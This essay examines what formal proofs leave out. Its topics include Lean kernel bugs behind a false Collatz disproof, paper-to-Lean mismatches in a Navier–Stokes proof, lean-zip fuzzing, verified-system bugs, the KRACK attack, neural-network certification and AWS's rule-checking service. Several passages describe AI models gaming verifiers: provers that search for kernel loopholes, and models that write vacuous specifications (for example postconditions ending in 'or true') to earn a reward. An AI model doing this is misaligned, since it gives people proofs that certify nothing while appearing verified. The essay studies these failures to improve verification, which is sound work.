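On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement from which anything follows, and reported a bug in the kernel. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

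In his postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, de Moura explains that when the kernel processed certain definitions that refer to themselves inside other types, it dropped some of the parameters before checking them. An invalid expression in those parameters could therefore go undetected. The elaborator does check them, so ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug, but the disproof bypassed the elaborator by sending a definition directly to the kernel. The bug was in the kernel's code and did not affect Lean's logic.

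Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had a different bug. Nanoda checked the parameters that Lean's kernel missed, but it failed to check a name in another kind of expression. The disproof hid an expression of that kind from Lean's kernel, and nanoda wrongly accepted it. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

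Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean's kernel, suggested that models had become strong enough to find both bugs at about the same time.

According to the notes that Lean (2026) published with the fix, the bug got past even Comparator, the manual's "gold standard", which at the time used only the official kernel. Comparator's sandbox and challenge file don't help if the kernel accepts a proof of False.

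Lean (2026) had already fixed another bug on 22 July, which Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Only malicious code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, so it did not affect Comparator. A release on 10 August listed twelve changes to the kernel and related code. According to Lean (2026), two of them fixed soundness bugs that affected Comparator users, including the Collatz bug. Several of the others only made the kernel more robust. Alpöge's proof uses a later version of Lean, which includes these fixes.

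The bugs found in Lean over those three weeks had been there before anyone looked for them this hard, though finding so many could be a reason to trust Lean less. In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for such bugs and obtained seven proofs of False in Rocq, another proof checker, and none in Lean's official kernel. Four months later, people working with other AI tools found proofs of False in Lean as well. A search that finds nothing is therefore evidence about the bugs that one model can find, and that evidence becomes weaker as models improve.

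### What several checkers add

The Hindustan Times article argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. The Collatz case supports this, since the two bugs were unrelated. But it also shows that one proof can use two different bugs.

How much a second kernel adds depends on where the false proof comes from. Suppose an honest mistake has a one in a thousand chance of getting past each kernel. The chance that it gets past both is one in a million if the kernels' errors are independent, but still one in a thousand if one kernel is a copy of the other. Real kernels fall between these cases. Lean4lean, for example, also had the Collatz bug because its code for handling these definitions was translated from the official kernel.

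A prover that searches for loopholes is different, because it can try many proofs and keep the one that passes. It can succeed only if every kernel has an exploitable bug and a single proof can exploit them all. If each of six kernels had a 10% chance of such a bug, independently of the rest, the chance that all six did would be one in a million. If Lean's two kernels and lean4lean always shared their bugs, there would in effect be four kernels, and the chance would rise to one in ten thousand. The 10% figure is only an illustration, and the true chances may well have fallen since the repairs of July and August. Combining six bugs in one proof would also be much harder than combining two.

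Different kernels still share some premises. They all implement the same logic, and for the Riemann Hypothesis they all used the same statement, so none of the six would catch a mistake in either. Errors the exporter makes in the proof are less of a concern, as long as it exports the right statement. A working kernel would normally reject a garbled proof, and any garbled version it accepted would still be a valid proof of that statement.

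The two checkers that come with a proof of their own soundness are the best protection against an attacker searching for bugs, because they do not rely on every bug happening to be useless to the attacker. They still require trust in whoever checked the soundness proof. Sutherland also built con-leche with Lean's compiler, which the proof may not cover.

### A theorem that holds and a paper that may not

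On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another of the great open problems: whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth. OpenAI's answer was that such a flow can break down after a finite time. It released a paper and several hundred thousand lines of Lean, which it described as a formalization of the paper's results.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared a paper with its Lean proof. They found that the Lean proof takes a different route in places and proves different intermediate results. They argue that Lean's acceptance of the code gives no assurance that the paper is right, but they do not say that it is wrong.

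They illustrate the problem with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 and the claim that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but their argument for it is bad. It says that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is negative, but at x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. When a user asked ChatGPT to write this argument as a Lean proof, it instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was correct.

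A model drafts a Lean proof with the written argument as a guide, submits it, and revises it until Lean accepts it. The procedure doesn't test whether the final proof still follows the written argument, so the two can differ. If the written argument contains a mistake, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

One mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work is a clear case of a correct proof of a wrongly formalized statement. A lemma in the paper takes a smooth function F, solves an equation in which F is the input, and limits how sharply the solution can vary. With ‖·‖ₘ for a measure of the size of a function and its first m derivatives, and C and K for constants that depend on m, the two versions are:

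- in the paper: ‖solution‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- in Lean: ‖solution‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean version needs one more derivative of F than the lemma in the paper. A function can have small fourth derivatives and very large fifth ones, so the Lean result is weaker and proving it does not establish the paper's lemma. Both proofs sum an infinite series, but the Lean proof needs the extra derivative because it uses a series whose terms shrink faster.

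Elsewhere, the paper bounds a quantity in terms of one measure of the flow, while the Lean proof bounds it in terms of two, and neither bound can simply replace the other. Bastounis and colleagues report that finding such mismatches took slow, careful work by hand, and they expect there are more.

None of this necessarily affects the main theorem. F has derivatives of every order, so later steps may well still work with a fifth derivative, and Lean checked those steps against the version in the Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen himself thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. De Moura told Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that the Lean proof had passed checkers people had built themselves.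 The magazine adds that mathematicians were still discussing whether the theorem answers the original question, which a proof checker cannot determine.

A mathematician who uses the paper's lemma with four derivatives, believing that Lean has verified it, would be relying on a statement that Lean never checked. She can cite the final theorem if she accepts its formal statement, but she has to check the lemma herself or use the weaker version.

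Timothy Chow had already made this distinction in December 2025, in the discussion that Rute opened. He thought that certifying a proof of a famous conjecture was not easy, but that certifying a lemma in a preprint was considerably harder. An average referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean theorem is the same as the one in the text, even with a helpful author. Most published results are more like that lemma than like the Riemann Hypothesis. For statements outside Mathlib, the Lean community asks for a Lean expert to confirm the translation.

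Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, so no program can translate all of it faithfully. Their argument concerns the worst case, so how often a model mistranslates an ordinary lemma still has to be measured.

### What would settle the remaining doubt

If several checkers accepted a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, we could estimate the remaining doubt by adding the chance that the formal statement is wrong, the chance that all the checkers failed together, and the chance that Lean's logic is inconsistent. Reducing each of these doubts would take different work.

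There is good reason to trust the statement. It is one sentence long, experts had published it before there was a proof, and anyone who still doubts it can ask for more equivalent forms, such as Lagarias's inequality. A seriously wrong definition would be unlikely to have many of the right consequences.

The most useful additional checker would share as little as possible with Lean. Elliot Glazer suggested in the same discussion that an automatic translation into Metamath would allow this. A person could read Metamath's 300-line checker in an afternoon. Proof checkers also need to be tested against attacks by the strongest available models before anyone relies on them, and again whenever stronger models appear. The Collatz case suggests that an easier precaution for anyone checking a new AI-written proof today is to use current versions of at least two kernels.

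Another proof in Lean cannot settle whether Lean's logic is consistent. Mathematicians could reduce this part of the doubt about the Riemann Hypothesis by proving it from weaker axioms. Few of them worry about it, since a contradiction in set theory would undermine far more than this one theorem.

A proof that people understand would help with all of this because it would not depend on the checkers, but no such proof exists yet. Alpöge says he released the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Rubinstein used three companies' AI systems to help write a 265-page draft that explains the zeta function case in classical terms. The draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, but it does not fully prove any of them.

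The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the solution, but its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. If Rubinstein or others can fill in the thirteen statements by hand during that time, the theorem will have a second proof, and any errors in it are unlikely to be the same as Lean's.

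## What proofs about programs and neural networks leave out

A proof about a program needs premises that a proof in pure mathematics does not, because a program runs on a machine, takes whatever input people give it and is meant to be useful. The specification has to describe what people want from the program, and the machine and the underlying software have to behave as the proof assumes. Neural networks are programs too, but people rarely know how to write down what a good one should do, and the proofs about them cover much less.

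### What the lean-zip theorem covers

The main theorem about lean-zip, Claude's Lean version of the compression library zlib, is that compressing data below a certain size and then decompressing it gives back the original data. The theorem covers only the decompression of data that lean-zip's own compressor produced. In practice, people decompress files from the internet, which may be damaged or come from an attacker, and the theorem guarantees nothing about those files.

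In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who three months later reported the kernel bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, had a Claude agent look for bugs in lean-zip. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), Gopinathan first deleted the theorems and documentation, because an agent that knew about the proofs might have given up early. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, running the program on many randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. It also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib. It found two bugs in about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs.

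One flaw in lean-zip lets an attacker crash the program (a denial of service). The header of a ZIP archive lists how much compressed data the archive holds, and lean-zip requests that much memory without comparing the number with the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive with a listed size of several exabytes (several billion gigabytes) makes the program run out of memory. The ordinary unzip program checks the number first. Nobody had written a specification for lean-zip's archive reader, and the library contains no theorems about it.

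The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for jobs such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because it needs 24 bytes for its own records. It did this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero when they reach 2^64. If a header claims 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum is

(2^64 − 1) + 24 = 2^64 + 23, which becomes 23.

The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and read the rest of the file into them. The excess data overwrote neighbouring memory. Attackers can sometimes use this fault, called a heap overflow, to take control of a program. Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April, and such a request now causes an out-of-memory error.

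Neither bug contradicts the theorem. The theorem covers the functions that compress and decompress, and the archive reader is a separate function. In Lean's logic, memory never runs out and reserving it never goes wrong, so applying the theorem to a real machine requires the premise that the machine behaves the same way. The overflow made that premise false for some inputs, and an attacker could have exploited it. This is an example of Fetzer's distinction between an algorithm and a running program.

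Commenters on Hacker News disagreed about whether the title of Gopinathan's post was fair. Some objected that Lean had proved exactly what its developers claimed, and that both bugs were elsewhere. Gopinathan replied that people who lose their bitcoins to an overflow will take little comfort in its being in the runtime. The title is unfair as a description of the theorem, but it is a reasonable warning to anyone who took the theorem to mean that the library had no bugs.

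The agent found no memory errors in the Lean code, mostly because of the language itself. A Lean program can normally read an array element only if someone has proved that the element exists or the program checks for it while running, so overflows are rare even in Lean code without theorems. The original C library lacks this protection. *zlib security audit by 7asecurity* (James, 2026) reports a heap overflow in it that the auditors rated highly severe, and OSV's *CVE-2026-85091* (2026) describes another, published in September. Both are in functions that write compressed files, not in the compression algorithm. The auditors and the agent examined different functions by different methods, so their counts do not measure how much safer the Lean version is.

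### Where the bugs in verified software are

Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If two of the compiled programs print 7 and a third prints 8, the third compiler is probably wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code.

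One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of the program. Yang and colleagues found six wrong-code bugs in the stage that reads the C source, which the proof did not cover. In one case, CompCert compared −1 with a number that was always 0 or 1, but treated both as numbers that cannot be negative. This turned −1 into a huge positive number, so the comparison gave the wrong result.

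Two more bugs came from a false premise about the processor. CompCert's description of the PowerPC chip allowed a certain instruction to contain a number of any size, but the real chip has room for only 16 bits. CompCert put −44,432 in that instruction, which does not fit. The assembler, which processes the compiler's output, detected the error.

The middle stages of a compiler rearrange a program to make it faster. Yang and colleagues found bugs in these stages in every compiler they tested except CompCert, where they found none after about six years of processor time. Partly because of their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the stage that reads the source code.

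Ordinary compilers later did about as well on the same kind of test. John Regehr, one of Yang's co-authors, ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and found no errors in it and one bug in GCC, a widely used unverified compiler. In another million, using CompCert 2.1, he found no errors in CompCert, GCC or Clang. But the developers of GCC and of LLVM, on which Clang is built, had spent years fixing bugs that Csmith found, so they had in effect tuned their compilers to this test. CompCert's proof also applies to programs that Csmith would never generate.

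*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several computers and has a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols, the rules the computers follow to stay in agreement.

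| Where they found bugs | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | 0 | |
| Code that connects the protocol to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi's server expected each request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when one did not |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

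The bug in IronFleet's build tool shows how a small mistake outside a proof can void its guarantee. IronFleet came with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover failed to start. The build tool read only the first line of the output, which listed no errors, and missed the later line about the crash. It then reported that every program had passed, including programs that asserted a falsehood.

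For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues reviewed a year of bug reports for four unverified systems that do similar work. Of the 555 bugs in their sample, 12 were in protocols, and every system had at least one protocol bug. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems have far more features and users. Still, finding no bugs in the verified protocols is striking, because protocols are notoriously hard to get right. The table covers only three verified systems and 16 bugs, so the proportions could easily be different in other systems.

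The connecting code and the specifications came to only a few hundred lines per system, a tiny fraction of the trusted base, so developers know where to look for bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for just these parts, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

Faults in unverified programs can cluster in similar places. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes using a tool to check a model of a payment program for sequences of events with bad outcomes. All seven faults found were in the code that handles failures. For example, if a customer's bank approved only part of a payment, the program could record a charge of $16.80 for an order of $21.80 and mark the order as paid. The unmodified program did the same when run with a simulated payment service.

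De Moura expects fewer problems at the boundaries as more software comes with proofs. He argues that two components are certain to work together if both satisfy a shared specification. That is true when both have proofs, but every verified program eventually interacts with something unverified, such as a network, a disk or a person.

Amazon's Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, shows one way to handle such a boundary. Its developers proved theorems about a model in Lean, but customers use a Rust version about ten times as long. The theorems apply to the Rust version only on the premise that the two behave alike, which the developers test. According to de Moura, they give both versions about 100 million random requests every night and compare the answers. One night without a mismatch would support, with 95% confidence, a mismatch rate below about three in 100 million for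 requests like the random ones, but an attacker's requests may be very different.

### The attack on WPA2

WPA2 protects most Wi-Fi traffic of the past two decades. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, which includes a proof about the exchange of messages, or handshake, with which a device joins such a network. They proved that the key stays secret and that the device and the network can each confirm the other's identity. Twelve years later Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), showed that an attacker within radio range could read some of the traffic anyway:

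1. The network sends the third of the handshake's four messages. The device installs the key, sets its packet counter to the starting value and replies.
2. The attacker blocks the reply, so the network sends the third message again.
3. The device installs the same key again and resets the counter.
4. The device's next packets use counter values that it has already used with this key.

The last step is dangerous because the device turns the key and the counter into a stream of random-looking bits and combines each message bit with one stream bit. The result is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Suppose the stream is 1011 and the device sends the message 0110 as 1101. After the reset, it uses the same stream again and sends the message 1100 as 0111. An attacker who can guess the first message, as is often possible, can combine 0110 with 1101 to get the stream, then combine the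 stream with 0111 to get the second message, 1100.

The attacker never learns the key, so the 2005 theorem is still true. Its model covered the handshake messages but not when a device starts using the key, so a device could install the same key twice without violating anything in the model. Wi-Fi users care whether strangers can read their messages, and the secrecy of the key was only a stand-in for that.

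Manufacturers fixed the fault so that a repeated message no longer resets the counter. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a more detailed model, which includes the counters and how keys are installed, and proved the repaired protocol secure within it. Their model is a better premise than the old one, but to add those details in 2005, someone would have had to suspect that they mattered.

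### Specifications that every program meets

A program's specification usually consists of a precondition P, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition Q, which describes what the output must be like. The program meets the specification if its output satisfies Q whenever the input satisfies P and the program finishes. So the specification has the form "if P, then Q".

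In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so if no input satisfies a specification's precondition, every program meets the specification. Programmers call such a specification vacuous. *VerusEval* (2026), a study of specifications that language models write for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, points out that every program also meets a specification whose postcondition is always true. In both cases a verifier correctly accepts the program, but we learn nothing about the program from the proof.

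Suppose a program has to find the largest number in a list. A good precondition is that the list is not empty, and a good postcondition is that the output is in the list and no number in the list is larger. There are four ways to go wrong:

| Mistake | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too weak | Any list, even an empty one | No program can pass, because an empty list has no largest number |
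| Precondition too strong | The list is empty and contains 5 | Every program passes |
| Postcondition too weak | The output is in the list | A program that returns the first number passes |
| Postcondition too strong | The output is in the list and is larger than every number in the list | No program can pass, because no number is larger than itself |

When no program can pass, the programmer soon notices, because the proof keeps failing. When a wrong program passes, everything looks fine.

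Experts make these mistakes too. Chapar came with an example program in which one person uploads a photo and then posts "Uploaded", and another person who sees the post looks for the photo. The program was supposed to check that the photo was there. Instead, it checked that the post was not empty, which the "if" just before it had already established, so the check could never fail. Fonseca and colleagues fixed it by replacing one word.

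*Bounded Loops* (2026) traces checks for vacuity to 2001 work by Beer and colleagues on model checkers, which are programs that search every state a system can reach. A rule such as "every request gets a reply" holds vacuously in a system that never receives a request, and their method detected such cases. Commercial model checkers now do this routinely. According to *Bounded Loops*, the software that runs AI agents has nothing similar, although it often relies on handwritten checks to decide whether an agent has finished its task.

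### Specifications written by AI models

If developers reward a model whenever a verifier accepts its work, the model can earn the reward by writing a specification that requires nothing of the program. *Re:Form* (2025), a study of training models to write specifications in Dafny, gives examples. One postcondition required −1.111 to equal −1.111. Others ended in "or true", which makes any statement true.

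Most mistakes are less obvious. *VERINA* (2025) tests models on programming tasks in Lean that require code, a specification and a proof. The best model it tested wrote a correct specification for only about half of the tasks. In one task, the precondition should require that neither of two input lists repeats a number and that every number in one list also appears in the other. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote "True" as the precondition, which drops all three conditions.

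Newer models make subtler mistakes. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tested models on problems from programming contests. In one problem, the program must find pairs of numbers whose only common divisor is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepts 3 and 6, which share the divisor 3. In another, the program must find the best rectangle by a certain measure, but the model's specification required only a possible rectangle. A verifier could certify a wrong program against either specification.

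In a third problem, the contest's organisers promise that some point lies in all the rectangles except possibly one. Both GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro left this out of the precondition. That mistake is less dangerous, because without the promise nobody can prove that a program finds such a point. These failures were selected, so they show what kinds of mistakes the models make but not how often.

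Translating a specification back into English does not always expose the problem. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports on a theorem about the Fresnel integrals, which physicists use to describe how light bends around edges. The formal version seemed faithful when translated back, but a review of the proof showed that two premises about how the zeros are listed contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, as it did from Air Canada's two rules.

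The researchers therefore added an automatic check that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the most likely reason is a contradiction in the premises. The check can miss a contradiction that the proof does not use, and it does not test for postconditions that are too weak.

Fonseca and colleagues suggest looking for weak postconditions by breaking the program on purpose. They changed seven lines of IronFleet so that its servers no longer recognised duplicate requests, and the verifier accepted the damaged version. IronFleet's developers knew that their specification did not cover duplicates and did not consider this a bug. A tool that makes such changes at random needed an average of 18 attempts in one function, and about 8,000 in another, to find a change that the verifier accepted.

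People can also use a simple program as the specification instead of writing a separate one. De Moura wrote a three-line program for transforming a tree of data and asked an AI model for a more efficient version, with a proof that the two always give the same result. The model returned 70 lines of code and proof. Most programmers can judge a simple program more easily than a logical formula. But if the simple program is wrong, so is the efficient one, and a proof that their outputs agree does not cover running time or memory use.

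AI-written specifications are already useful for finding bugs. *Specula* (2026) describes a tool that writes specifications for existing systems and searches for violations. It reported 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. The tool's developers have sent 89 to the systems' maintainers, who have confirmed 68 so far. A bad specification does limited harm here, because a false alarm wastes a maintainer's time and a missed bug leaves the system as it was. But when a developer uses the same specification to argue that a program is safe, a missing condition makes one of the argument's premises false.

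This matters more as proofs take less time to write. According to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), the team behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. ImperialViolet's author wrote a decompressor in Lean and found that several language models could, in about 20 minutes, prove strong properties of the part that builds the decoding tables. If a proof takes 20 minutes, most of the remaining work is deciding what to prove, and *VERINA* and *Verus-SpecGym* suggest that models should not yet do that without supervision.

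### Certifying a neural network

For a neural network that recognises traffic signs, nobody can write a postcondition such as "the output is 'stop' exactly when the image shows a stop sign", because there is no formal definition of what a stop sign looks like. Researchers instead prove a weaker property, that small changes to a particular input will not change the network's answer.

Suppose a very small network takes two numbers, x and y, and computes the score 2x − y + 0.5. It answers "stop" if the score is positive and "go" otherwise. For the input (1, 1) the score is 1.5, so the answer is "stop". If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.2, both x and y lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The score is lowest when x is as small as possible and y as large as possible, and highest in the opposite case:

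- lowest: 2 × 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.9
- highest: 2 × 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1

The score stays positive, so the answer is certified for every change in this range. If the attacker can change each number by up to 0.6, the lowest score is 2 × 0.4 − 1.6 + 0.5 = −0.3, and the answer is not certified. In this network the failure is real, because the input (0.4, 1.6) produces "go". The certificate also doesn't establish that "stop" was right. If "stop" was wrong, the certificate guarantees that the network will give the same wrong answer throughout the certified range.

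In larger networks, which have many layers, this method, called interval bound propagation, computes a range for each number in a layer from the ranges in the layer before. The ranges can become much too wide. Suppose one layer computes u = x + y and v = x + y, and the score is u − v + 1, which is always 1. With changes of up to 0.6, u and v each lie between 0.8 and 3.2. The method does not track that u and v are equal, so it gives a lowest score of 0.8 − 3.2 + 1 = −1.4. Like any conservative model, it fails to certify some right answers, although it never certifies a wrong one.

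Exact methods avoid this by splitting the problem into cases. Most units in these networks output either zero or their input, so n undecided units can produce up to 2^n cases. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Even so, they verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units each.

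Certificates of this kind have two premises: the attacker stays within the range, and the computer's arithmetic is exact.

There is good evidence against the premise that attackers will change each pixel only slightly, which certificates usually rely on. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, which changed a few parts of the image a great deal. The network they attacked misread the sign in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car. Researchers can also certify against stickers of a given size, but an attacker can then try something else, such as tilting the sign. For text, even defining a small change is hard, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

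The premise that arithmetic is exact is false because computers round, as Hatfield-Dodds pointed out. Rounding would hardly matter in the example above, where the lowest score is 0.9, but it can matter when the lowest score is barely above zero. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), took an ordinary trained network and found images whose classification a verifier had wrongly guaranteed. Dániel Zombori and colleagues, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), designed networks in which rounding made important terms disappear, so a verifier certified them even though they were easy to fool.

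Engineers can repair this premise by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and allowing for the order in which the real hardware adds numbers. No similar repair exists for the premise about attackers, who choose their changes after seeing the certificate.

Network size also limits what can be proved. The annual competition for network verifiers has included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. A small language model with three billion parameters is more than twenty times larger. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of transformers, the type of network behind language models. But those transformers had one layer and only had to find the largest of a few numbers.

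Statistical methods can handle bigger networks. They classify many noisy copies of an image, take the most common answer and calculate how much an attacker would have to change the image to change that answer. The guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues certified correct answers for 71% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes of total size up to 0.5. On this scale, changing one colour value of one pixel from black to full brightness has size 1.

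For getting reliable outputs from a large network, a proof about the output is more useful than a proof about the network. The lean-zip theorem, for example, does not depend on any premise about Claude.

### Measuring failures in use

None of this evidence shows how much less often verified programs fail in actual use. Yang and colleagues counted errors on random programs, and Fonseca and colleagues counted bugs without knowing how often users would run into them.

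*Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) comes closer because it starts from real faults. It took 73 pieces of code with known memory errors from four operating systems for small devices, and tested whether proofs about each piece would have exposed the errors. The proofs exposed about three-quarters of them. But the study covers only published memory errors, which may be easier to detect than the rest.

A controlled comparison could settle the question. Several teams or AI agents would write the same library from the same description with the same budget. Half would spend it on testing and half on specifications and proofs. Users would get one version or the other at random, and someone outside the teams would record each failure and trace it to the verified code, the specification, the connecting code or the machine.

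A popular library is used often enough to compare the failure rates of its proved and tested versions. If the tested versions fail once in a million uses, 30 million uses of the proved versions without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that they fail less than a tenth as often. Deliberate attacks are too rare in ordinary use to show up in these figures, so attackers with equal budgets would also have to try to break both kinds.

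Such an experiment would have taken a great deal of work when proofs took ten times as long as programming. If proofs now take minutes, most of the work is in recording and tracing the failures. If most failures of the proved versions come from the connecting code, as in Fonseca's three systems, developers would do better to test that code than to prove another theorem about the core.

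## Whether rules in ordinary language can become trustworthy premises

Airlines, hospitals and legislatures write their rules in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them into formal statements before a solver can use them. When an AI model does the translating, researchers call it autoformalization. A translation is faithful if it has the same meaning as the original. Solvers can't confirm that a translation is faithful, because they only compare formal statements with each other. Mathematicians also face this problem when theorems are misformalized, but they can agree in advance on the wording of one famous conjecture. An airline has dozens of rules, and every customer's question is a new text to translate.

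Amazon Web Services (AWS) has offered such a service, called Automated Reasoning checks, to all its customers since August 2025. The approach goes back to research systems such as Logic-LM and LINC, both from 2023, in which a language model translated a problem into logic and another program did the reasoning. Those systems translated the rules again for every question, whereas AWS translates them once, so a customer can correct the translated rules before anyone relies on them.

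### From a fare rule to a verdict

Suppose Air Canada had used such a check with the rule on its linked page, which excluded requests made after the travel was complete. The chatbot then tells Moffatt that someone who has already travelled can still apply within 90 days. Checking this answer takes four steps, and something can go wrong at each:

1. A language model translates the document into formal rules, such as "if the travel is complete, the request does not earn the lower fare". If it writes "if the first flight has left" instead, the rule also excludes people who apply between their outbound and return flights, as Moffatt did.
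2. A language model translates the answer into a premise ("the travel is complete and the ticket is less than 90 days old") and a conclusion ("the request earns the lower fare"). If it leaves out that the travel is complete, the solver examines a more innocent claim than the one the customer will read.
3. A solver compares the answer with the rules, and here it finds that they exclude the conclusion. Solvers seldom make mistakes, but they can run out of time, and any conclusion follows from contradictory rules.
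4. A program or a language model puts the result into words. It might write "you may qualify" when the solver has found that the customer does not.

Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) published AWS's method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the service in use. Three language models translate each answer, and by default all three translations must agree. The table shows the main results, assuming that the airline's rules require a death certificate and a request made before the travel is complete.

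| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows | "You asked before flying and have a death certificate, so you get the lower fare." |
| Invalid | The rules exclude the conclusion | "Your travel is complete, but you can still get the lower fare." |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion may be true or false | "You asked before flying, so you get the lower fare." |
| Impossible | The premise contradicts the rules | Any answer about a late request within 90 days, if the airline has loaded both of Air Canada's rules |
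| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree | "You asked after your flight", said to someone who has yet to fly home |
| No translations | The rules have no terms for the subject | "Your dog travels free." |

Only "Valid" counts as approval. Before testing the conclusion, the solver checks whether the premise contradicts the rules. Without this check, every answer about a request made within 90 days but after the travel was complete would have been valid, because Air Canada's two rules contradict each other in that case.

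An and colleagues show what a solver adds with an invented park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, and any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits, which are worth $1, cost $0.60 and come in batches of five, but using them reduces the senior discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no. Her two options are:

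- without credits: (37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10 = $35.75
- with $15 of credits, which cost $9: (37.50 × 0.75 + 10 − 15 + 9) × 1.10 = $35.34

So she can get in if she buys credits. The solver found this option and returned "Satisfiable". Two language models asked to judge the answer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, dismissed the credits as a bad deal and approved the chatbot's "no".

But this result depends on reading "the final expense" as the money the visitor spends. If the tax applies to the whole fee of $38.13, including the part she pays with credits, the second option costs $35.94 and the chatbot was right. Someone at the park has to choose between the two readings because the solver cannot.

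### What the 99% figure measures

In AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), the company claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". It repeated the 99% the following June in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). AWS may have based this figure on tests of its own, but the 99% in its researchers' paper measures something else. They call it soundness and define it as

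1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all decisions).

The name is confusing, because an argument is sound only if its premises are true, and this is a statistic about approvals.

An and colleagues started from ConditionalQA, a set of questions about 59 documents with human-written answers. They turned correct answers into wrong ones, for example by removing a condition or reversing the claim. This gave them 377 correct answers and 186 that the check should refuse. They ran the check on each three times, for 1,689 decisions. It approved 10 wrong answers, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. Of the 1,131 decisions on correct answers, it approved 169 and refused the other 962 (85%). Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42%.

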